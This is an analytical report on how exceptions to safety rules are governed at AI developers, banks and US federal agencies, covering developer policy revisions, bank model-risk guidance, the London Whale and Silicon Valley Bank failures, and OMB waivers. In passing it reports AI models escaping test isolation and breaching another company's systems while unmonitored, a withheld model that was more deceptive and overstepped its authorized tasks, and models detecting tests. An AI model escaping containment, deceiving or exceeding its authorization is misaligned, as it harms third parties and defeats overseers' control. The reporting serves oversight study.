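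Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. Version 3 replaced the commitment to pause with plans for Anthropic and recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

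Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. In return, it added Risk Reports and public safety goals. In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more accountable.

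An obvious objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise most likely to put it at a disadvantage. It already had competitors in 2023, when it made that promise without a condition about them. The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an important threshold for AI research, but had written that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A company in that position has both a good scientific reason and a commercial reason to rewrite its thresholds.

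Critics have since attacked Anthropic's risk-taking more broadly. By late November, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement about it, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which publishes that newsletter, led the statement and released it the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, which raised more than $81 billion. Amodei maintains that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

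Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and not all of the changes weakened it. The April 29 version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July version narrowed the threshold for automated research, so that it would not count as crossed if AI merely kept progress from slowing down. Anthropic nevertheless announced four months later that it had met the threshold. Even so, revisions every few weeks make it hard for outsiders to hold a company to its rules.

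In April 2025, OpenAI removed models' ability to persuade people from the dangers its safety framework tracks, which is a form of reclassification. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that usage rules and investigations could deal with it better. A model that is extremely good at manipulating voters therefore needs no exception from the framework, although OpenAI's usage rules still prohibit using it for that.

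### Breaches that the companies disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four ways it had failed to meet the policy's exact terms. It had completed one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an update. Some tests had lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The tests in one subject were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

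Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It corrected its process for missing test methods by starting to track them systematically. For the late tests, it instead extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work. A three-day delay is weak evidence that a deadline needs to be three months longer, though the explanation may well be true. Banks have also changed a measure or a limit after a breach. An organization that does this should record the breach and the new rule separately, so that the new rule does not make the old breach look harmless.

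The disclosure deserves credit because outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay. Under the current policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives an update every quarter. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of any confirmed breach with a material safety risk. It may also tell the public, but doesn't have to. About once a year, it must hire an outside firm to check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

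OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2026, when its models escaped the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Its chief scientist said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

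It is unclear whether this breached policy. OpenAI's baseline had a gap, because the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every test or training run with tools. But an exception request should cover a decision like reducing a model's safeguards for a test, and the requester would have had to name a compensating control. The isolation was the only remaining barrier, and an approver could have asked what would happen if it failed.

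### What the EU and California require

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Its safety chapter requires a developer to decide whether a model's systemic risks, those large enough to affect society as a whole, are acceptable.

The developer must first write down its criteria for accepting each risk. These normally include measurable tiers of model capability, with at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must then apply the criteria with a safety margin, in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards work less well than expected. It may proceed only if it finds each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risk and assess it again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or withhold the model.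 The code also requires the developer to make suitable executives responsible for managing these risks, which comes close to naming a risk owner.

The safety margin improves on "sufficiently minimize" because the developer has to explain how it dealt with uncertainty. But the developer still chooses the criteria, though the EU's AI Office can question that choice. Campos and colleagues worry that a company's risk tolerance simply follows from what it is willing to release, and that worry applies here too.

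Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

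This makes an unrecorded exception legally risky, but the company can still change the rule if it publishes its reasons. A well-advised company will probably write flexible rules and revise them early. The 30 days also mean that a change could take effect before the public hears of it, whereas Anthropic promises to publish changes to its own policy by the day they take effect. The $1 million fine is about 1/81,000 of what Anthropic raised from investors in November, so embarrassment and lawsuits are likely to matter more.

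The laws may not cover the companies' best-known policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code. It described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate documents. A company could therefore break its voluntary policy without breaking the framework it published for regulators, so anyone alleging a violation has to check which document contains the promise.

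### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. It did not believe the model had that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but was confident that it had complied with the law.

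The framework's text partly supports each side. For models with High cybersecurity ability, it requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no condition about autonomy. That favors the critics, although the requirement concerns use inside OpenAI and not the public release. The phrase about long-range autonomy is in the neighboring description of the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities might get around the company's controls. A reader could take this as the reason for the safeguard, and so as a limit on when it applies.

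The critics' reading seems more natural, since a company that wants to make a requirement conditional can write the condition into it. But it matters more that OpenAI interpreted its own unclear rule in a way that allowed its release. If someone outside the release team had settled the meaning in writing beforehand, the company could have granted an exception, with reasons and an end date, or shown that it did not need one.

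### Models that the companies held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than accept the risk of releasing it in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

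OpenAI could have released the model with extra monitoring as a compensating control, or decided that the standard was too strict. The case shows that a company's internal tests can stop a commercial release even when its published rules would allow it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Refusing to release the model may have been easier because OpenAI had a replacement close to ready, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released that same month.

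Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In February, the company had declined to promise that it would stop while others continued. It can evidently still choose to delay releases on its own, but it could reverse that decision more easily than it could break a promise.

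A model withheld from the public still poses risks if the company uses it internally. Anthropic's policy addresses some of these risks by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any model it has publicly analyzed. The company's researchers may have been using the model for weeks by the time the analysis is published.

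## How banks handle models that have not passed their checks

Banks also use models before anyone has finished checking them, and US regulators have published guidance on this since 2011. Most bank models produce numbers, such as how much a loan portfolio will lose or how much a bad day's trading could cost. Regulators call the potential for financial harm from a wrong or misused model "model risk".

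A wrong estimate can do damage for years before anyone notices. Suppose a model estimates expected losses on $10 billion of loans at 1% when the true figure is 2%. The bank sets aside $100 million too little and reports a higher profit than it earned. It also charges new borrowers too little, so it attracts more of the customers it has misjudged. Because the people involved like these results, banks have someone outside the lending business check the model. An accurate model can also cause losses if staff misuse it, for example by applying a model of home loans to hotel loans.

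### From the inventory to early use

A bank first needs a list of its models, because its risk staff can't check models they don't know about. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an inventory of models in use or under development. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* sets out a more detailed inventory, which should include unfinished repairs, the names of the people responsible for validation, and a comparison of each model's intended use with its actual use. That comparison can reveal exceptions that nobody requested, such as a branch using a car-loan pricing model for boat loans.

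The bank then rates each model by importance. In the US guidance, importance, or "materiality", depends on how much business the model affects and what it is for. UK banks also rate complexity, which can include how hard the model is to explain, and an independent reviewer reassesses the rating during validation.

The independent reassessment is valuable because the rating determines how much checking a model gets. A US bank that considers a model immaterial may only need to record it, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it material. A team in a hurry may therefore find it easier to seek reclassification, by arguing for a lower rating, than to request an exception.

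Validators then examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, and compare its predictions with what happened. The bank continues to monitor the model after it goes into use, because customers and markets change. The Federal Reserve wants the people who challenge a model to have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

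A bank sometimes needs a new model before validators have finished checking it. Suppose energy prices double, and a bank's old model for small-business loans, built on data from years of stable prices, no longer separates strong applicants from weak ones. A new model is ready, but validation will take three months. Until then, the bank can stop lending, keep using the old model, or use the new one before it has been fully checked. The new model may well be the safest option if the bank limits how it is used.

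The bank could limit the new model to 500 loans of at most $200,000 each, or $100 million in total. If the model underestimates the default rate by ten percentage points, and the bank loses 60% of each loan that defaults, the extra loss is $100 million × 0.10 × 0.60, or $6 million. The bank can decide beforehand whether it could afford that loss, without knowing how accurate the model is.

The cap works from the first day, but closer monitoring takes longer to help. If the model predicts that 4% of the 500 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. Thirty-five defaults would be strong evidence that the model is wrong. But borrowers rarely default in the first few weeks, so the bank would have to watch for earlier signs, such as a missed first payment.

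The bank also has to tell the people who rely on the model about its weaknesses. If the data included very few restaurants, loan officers need to know this so they can assess restaurants by hand. Otherwise they will treat a restaurant's score like any other.

### What changed in the US guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. It let a bank's control staff grant temporary exceptions to validation, subject to conditions such as deadlines for completing the validation and limits on the model's use. If a bank could not validate a model before using it, for example because it lacked data, it was supposed to document this, tell users and senior managers, and add compensating controls.

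On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. Validation still "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but an urgent business need may justify using the model earlier. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The new text does not define "urgent", specify who approves early use, or set a deadline for finishing the validation.

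Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and revised guidance, lists other requirements that disappeared. Banks no longer have to review every model at least once a year, and the board or its delegates no longer have to review model policies annually. The revised guidance also drops the suggestion that banks base validators' pay partly on how critical and unbiased their reviews are.

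| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before validation | Temporary exception from control staff | Possible in circumstances such as an urgent business need | Temporary exception, supported by senior management |
| Deadline | Suggested deadlines for completing validation | None | "Temporary", with no set length |
| Conditions | Limits on use and other compensating controls | Disclosure of weaknesses, plus controls such as limits or closer monitoring | Adjustments to the model's output, and reporting |
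| Checks on models in use | At least once a year | No set interval | Interval depends on the model's rating |
| Generative AI | Did not exist as a banking tool | Excluded | Not excluded |

The agencies also wrote in SR 26-2 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but they added in a footnote that supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank merely for departing from the text on early use, but can act if the bank's practice is unsafe.

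SR 11-7 was never formally binding either, but banks had good reason to treat it as a rule. It referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, notes that the US Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

The looser guidance in SR 26-2 lets a bank concentrate its reviews on the models that matter most. Suppose a bank has 600 models and each review takes a validator two weeks. Reviewing them all every year takes 1,200 weeks, or about 26 validators working 46 weeks each. If 400 of the models hardly matter, two-thirds of that time is spent on them. Under SR 26-2, the bank could spend longer reviewing each of the other 200 and still employ fewer validators.

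But validators have probably lost some bargaining power. When a trading desk wanted to start using a profitable model early, a validator could once reply that examiners expected a deadline. Now the validator has to argue for one without that support. Dropping the deadline also saves very little work, since setting one takes a minute, so it is the hardest of the changes to defend.

The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The senator warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

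### The UK kept the word "temporary"

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement *SS1/23* (2023) applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, so a model that understates risk lets a bank operate with too little capital.

Principle 5 of the statement covers how banks should handle weak models. In the text that took effect on May 17, 2024, Principle 5.3 reads, "Exceptions for model use should be temporary". Banks should also adjust the model's output, report the exception, and have the support of senior managers and others involved. In April 2026 the regulator made what it called low-impact amendments to the statement, and it now also expects these banks to assess their stress-test models against the statement.

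The draft in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP6/22* (2022) already contained the sentence about temporary exceptions, and the final version kept it unchanged. But the regulator deleted three clauses about what happens after staff report an exception. One set out the reporting duties of model owners and validators, another required banks to restrict the model's use, and the last required internal auditors to keep reviewing how the bank handled exceptions.

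Banks had complained that the draft was too prescriptive and that restricting a model might not always be appropriate. In *PS6/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority agreed that this could be true in some cases and left the process to each bank. The complaint about restrictions has some merit, because a bank with only one model for estimating its exposure to interest rates would have no estimate if it switched that model off. Under Principle 5.2, banks should still consider restrictions when a model has significant defects.

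The case for deleting the audit clause is weaker, because an auditor's review does not stop anyone from using a model. Internal auditors must still periodically assess a bank's whole system for managing model risk, but the bank could now go some time without anyone outside the process looking at its exceptions.

The UK definition of an exception is unusually broad. It covers models that a bank uses without approval or validation, or outside their intended purpose. It also covers models that stay in use despite persistently breaching their performance measures, or whose results do not match actual outcomes. A model can therefore become an exception because its predictions get worse, even if nobody has requested one. Banks should set a maximum tolerance for this in advance and act once a model exceeds it. Many AI exception processes have no such trigger and begin only when somebody fills in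 a form.

### Generative AI falls outside the US text

SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and some kinds of AI, but excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving". So a bank that wants to start using a chatbot before testing it cannot rely on the early-use rule, although the agencies still expect the bank's general risk management to cover the chatbot.

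In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, the OCC wrote that regulators planned to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. More than seven months later, the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which run to December 2, included no such request. A request for comment in September was about the risks of outside suppliers.

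On November 4, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term the US government adopted for artificial intelligence in an executive order that fall. In it, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider the consequences of failure before the sophistication of the technology. A simple rule-following agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

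The framework sets no new expectations for banks, according to a summary by another law firm, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation to a model's unpredictability and rate of change, and their internal reports may include exceptions to controls. Examiners thus have a list of subjects to ask about, but banks still have no agreed minimum requirements for using a generative model before it has passed its checks.

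The American Banker article on SR 26-2 supported removing a framework that does not fit, since applying rules for statistical models rigidly to language models had slowed careful projects too. It distinguished this from removing the framework without a replacement. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks must still confront these risks even if the technology changes too quickly for definitive guidance.

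The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, by contrast, applies its principles regardless of technology. It defined "model" to include methods that produce qualitative output, such as a system that recommends products to customers. A UK bank covered by these principles therefore has less room to argue that an AI system is outside the rules, though it still has to work out how to validate the system.

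### Adjustments laid over a weak model

A bank can also keep using a weak model and adjust its predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of borrowers in a town will default, but the bank has just learned that the town's largest factory is closing. Staff might raise the figure to 3%. Bankers call this an overlay or a post-model adjustment. It can be sensible because the closure is not yet in the data and retraining the model would take months.

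An adjustment that recurs every quarter is more worrying, because it suggests the model is leaving something out. If the model's errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, eight upward corrections in a row would happen by chance about one time in 256. The real odds are less extreme, since one recession can push errors in the same direction for several quarters, but after two years of similar corrections an omission is still the most likely explanation.

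Adjusting the total does not fix the individual predictions, and it can make further adjustments necessary. Suppose a bank lends equally to shops and restaurants, and its model predicts a 2% default rate for both. The true rates are 1% for shops and 5% for restaurants, which average 3%. Staff add one percentage point, which corrects the total, but the bank now prices every loan as if the risk were 3%. Its loans are too expensive for shops and too cheap for restaurants, so shops leave for other lenders and more restaurants apply. The average default rate then rises, and staff have to make a larger adjustment.

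Under the UK principles, banks should guard against this by showing the model's results both with and without the adjustment, so that managers can see how much of the answer came from staff. An independent reviewer should look for the underlying cause. Banks should also decide in advance how long an adjustment can last before it triggers validation and repair. If they repeatedly adjust for the same weakness, they should consider whether the model needs recalibrating or rebuilding.

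The regulator softened this part too. The draft required repair plans to ensure that "reliance on model adjustments will be reduced over time", but the final text requires only clear plans to address the model's limitations. Some respondents had called adjustments an important tool and worried that the rules would discourage them. Their concern was reasonable, because a bank that fears questions about its adjustments might not correct a figure it knows is wrong. SR 26-2 lists overlays and redevelopment among the possible responses to a failing model but doesn't describe when a bank should move from one to the other.

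### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

A bank can also end a breach by replacing the model that detected it. JPMorgan Chase did so in January 2012, during the "London Whale" trades. The main accounts are a January 2013 report by the bank's task force and *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published that March.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its portfolio included credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, its traders in London tripled the net size of these positions, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

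JPMorgan limited its risk using value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of the one-day loss that the bank would exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In mid-January the bank's total VaR was above its $125 million limit for four days in a row, largely because of the credit portfolio. On January 23, chief executive Jamie Dimon and chief risk officer John Hogan approved a temporary limit of $140 million until January 31.

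This exception had two senior approvers, a precise limit and an end date eight days away, so it would have looked good in any exception register. But the Chief Investment Office had also developed a new VaR model, which its staff knew would produce a lower risk figure. The bank's model reviewers approved the model on January 30, and it cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything to reduce their risk. The temporary limit could expire on time because the bank no longer needed it, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

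The office had some legitimate reasons for wanting a new model. It believed the old one exaggerated the risk, and new international capital rules were coming. But it pressed for a quick approval, and the review was poor. The calculation ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data between them. The reviewers knew this was error-prone and approved the model with a plan to automate the process. According to the task force, neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether anyone had carried out the plan.

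To measure how much a rate had changed, one spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates when it should have divided by their average. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, dividing the change of 2 by the average, 5, gives the correct result of 40%, while dividing by the sum, 10, gives 20%. The task force concluded that the mistake probably made the market look half as volatile as it was, which lowered the VaR.

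The bank still had other warnings. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits between January and April, most of them on measures other than VaR. On April 13 the bank reported that the office's VaR had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. On May 10 it went back to the old model, corrected the figure to $129 million and disclosed a loss of about $2 billion. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

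The bank approved the model nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. The guidance called for independent validation and compensating controls, but its stricter wording did not prevent the failure. An independent reviewer who approves a model on condition that it be repaired, and then never follows up on the repair, has in effect granted an exception with no end date.

### Silicon Valley Bank's changed assumption

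Silicon Valley Bank kept its model but changed one of its assumptions. The bank served technology companies and their investors, and grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its failure on April 28, 2023.

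The bank used a simulation model to estimate how much a rise in interest rates would reduce its economic value, meaning the value of its assets minus what it owed. The results had breached the bank's own limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, managers changed the model instead of reducing the risk. The changed model assumed that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer.

A hypothetical bank shows why the assumption about how long customers will keep their deposits matters so much. The bank has $100 billion of bonds and $90 billion of deposits, so its economic value is $10 billion. The bonds have a duration of four years, so they lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. A two-point rise costs the bank about $8 billion. Cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, and the model counts this as a fall in what the bank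 owes. The fall is bigger if the model assumes that customers will stay longer.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Net loss | Share of economic value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $8.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.2 billion | 62% |
| Three years | $8.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 26% |

If the bank's limit were a 30% loss, changing one number would turn a large breach into a pass, even though the bank's bonds and deposits stayed the same.

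Silicon Valley Bank based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers found it unsubstantiated. The deposits had grown too recently to provide much history, the bank's customers were unusual, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise. The bank was also removing hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

Rates then rose from near zero to more than 4% by the end of 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling bonds. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion in deposits that the model had treated as long-lasting. They were expected to request another $100 billion on March 10, when regulators closed the bank.

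Supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2022 supervisors issued a finding about how it modeled interest rate risk. The reviewers concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough to get the problems fixed. This complicates the argument over SR 26-2, because supervisors' right to criticize the bank achieved little without the will to enforce the criticism.

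### What an AI developer can take from this

The most useful lesson from both banks is to keep using the old measure alongside any new one that would end a breach. In the earlier invented example, an insurer switched off a violence filter on the condition that a substitute monitor stopped at least half of the harmful test requests. Suppose the monitor later stops only 45% of them. The product team argues that the test requests are unrealistic and writes a new set, of which the monitor stops 70%. The team may be right, but the new requests could also be easier to spot.

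The insurer can find out by running the monitor on both sets for a few months and reporting both scores. The exception should remain void until someone outside the product team explains the 25-point difference. That person should also read some of the requests, since the team will naturally emphasize the flaws in the old test when summarizing them. The same caution is warranted when AI developers revise their own release rules.

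Banks' limits on early use would also work well for AI. A company can release an untested feature to only 500 customers at first, just as a bank can cap its loans. The UK idea of a performance exception would help too. A filter whose catch rate drops below an agreed level would automatically need permission to stay in use, even if nobody had changed its settings.

Developers also use a kind of overlay. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine, engineers may add an instruction telling it not to discuss that medicine. This is a reasonable immediate fix. But if they have added 40 such instructions by the end of the year, the chatbot probably has a general problem with medical advice, and the instructions won't stop it from giving dangerous advice about a 41st drug. Counting the corrections by cause, as the UK principles suggest for banks, would reveal the general problem much sooner.

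Other parts of bank practice do not carry over to AI. A bank measures most of its risk in money, so it can compare a possible $6 million loss with the profit from lending. An AI developer has no similar unit for the harm from a leaked medical record or help with a weapon. A bank can also adjust a model's output more easily, because staff can add a percentage point to a loss estimate, while an AI developer can't fix a misleading paragraph by changing a number.

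Banks usually find out when their models are wrong. Borrowers miss payments, and markets reprice JPMorgan's positions every day, so its bad model lasted only a little over three months. But someone who misuses an AI model has no reason to report the result, and the harm may occur far from the developer's systems. The absence of visible trouble from an AI exception is therefore less reassuring than a year of accurate predictions from a loan model.

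Language models are also harder to validate than loan models, which take a fixed set of inputs, produce a number and behave the same way during a test as in normal use. A language model accepts almost any text and may detect a test and behave differently, and attackers keep looking for new wording that defeats its safeguards. A bank's "validated" label covers a stated use under stated conditions. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can honestly give that label only to a narrow use, such as summarizing claims for trained staff, and would have to treat any other use as not yet validated.

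## How US government agencies waive AI safeguards

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, listed the checks that US government agencies must complete on risky AI systems and named the officials who may waive them. It gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to complete the checks or stop using the AI. Very few agencies reported a waiver when the deadline came. Several had instead moved systems out of the category that needs the checks, and some had published no update.

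### Which uses need the checks

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, requires the checks only for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on someone's civil liberties, health, job or access to government benefits. For example, the definition would cover software that decides who gets a disability payment but not software that tidies up meeting notes.

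OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, facial recognition by law enforcement, fraud detection in government services, and hiring for federal jobs. An official can overcome the presumption by documenting that a particular use does not meet the definition and notifying the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency must appoint. The chief AI officer can reverse that finding at any time. Under OMB's definition, a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it and makes the final decision.

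An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use of AI. It must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, and provide human oversight. It must also offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public.

The impact assessment must include comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer can object but cannot block the system. The comments go to the person accepting the risk, who then signs. OMB wants agencies to place this responsibility at the lowest appropriate level, preferably with an official who answers for the results of the program using the AI. This gives each use something close to a named risk owner, but it also means that the business owner signs.

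Several of the practices are flexible. Agencies must test and review systems in use "where feasible", add a fail-safe "when practicable", and offer appeals "when appropriate". An agency that decides an appeal is not appropriate can therefore omit it without a waiver.

### Who can grant a waiver, and on what grounds

Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice, and the officer must coordinate with other relevant officials and may not delegate the decision. Each waiver covers a specific AI application or component. The officer must first assess the risk of that system in its setting, then determine in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

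The first ground for a waiver could cover a flood-warning system that an agency could test only by switching it off during hurricane season. The second is much broader because OMB does not define "unacceptable" or "critical".

The officer must record every waiver centrally and report it to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time, but must report that too. The officer must reassess a waiver if conditions change significantly, and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary and justification, as far as law and government policy allow. If it has no active waivers or findings to report, it must say so publicly.

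This procedure is more complete than any that an AI company has published for its customers' exceptions. But it sets no end date for waivers, so a waiver can continue for as long as the officer keeps certifying it, and OMB does not state that it lapses if the officer forgets. The rule does not require a compensating control either. The officer's independence is also doubtful, because OMB tells chief AI officers to promote AI adoption as well as manage its risks. OMB learns of a waiver only after the officer has granted it.

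### Relabeling became easier while the waiver test stayed the same

The Biden administration's earlier memo, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), applied similar practices to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI from December 2024. Both memos state the grounds for a waiver in the same words, although Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, described the newer standard as broader and more permissive. When M-24-10 was still a draft, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned that its wording would make the standard too easy for officials to meet.

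M-24-10 also let agencies ask OMB for an extension of up to one year, with no renewal. The agency had to explain why it could not comply in time, how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, and how it would eventually comply. These requirements, together with outside approval and a fixed end, made the exception well designed. In December 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) reported that 24 of its 29 deployed uses in the two categories complied, that OMB had approved short extensions for the other five, and that it needed no waivers.

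M-25-21 does not offer extensions of the compliance deadline, although it gave all agencies a year to comply. It added an exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration, without defining "limited". It also made it easier to reclassify an AI use presumed to need safeguards as one that doesn't, and an official other than the chief AI officer can now make that decision. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

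| Way to avoid a minimum practice under M-25-21 | Who decides | What the agency must write | When OMB hears | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Chief AI officer, who cannot delegate | A risk assessment and a finding on one of two grounds | Within 30 days | Every year |
| Finding that a presumed use is not high-impact | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer | Documentation of the finding | On request | No schedule |
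| Pilot | Chief AI officer | A certification, tracked centrally | No set time | No schedule |

A checklist at the end of M-25-21 mentions reporting both waivers and findings that a use is not high-impact to OMB, but the rule itself sets the 30-day deadline only for waivers. Agencies must publish summaries of both. An official who could plausibly use either route would still do less work and face less scrutiny by finding that the use is not high-impact. That finding also removes all seven practices, while a waiver lifts only the ones it names.

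### What agencies reported at the deadline

The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April 3, 2026 deadline for managing AI risks. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. Energy's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, and had reported the waiver to OMB.

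The Department of Energy listed the same tool as not high-impact, so the clearest waiver on the public record was for a check that the rule did not require. The laboratory may have applied the practices voluntarily, or the department may have changed the label after granting the waiver.

Energy also changed the labels on its two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 (an office assistant) and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabeled an AI records management system. These changes may well have corrected mistakes, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But because the agencies made them around a deadline, people are likely to ask whether the deadline was the reason.

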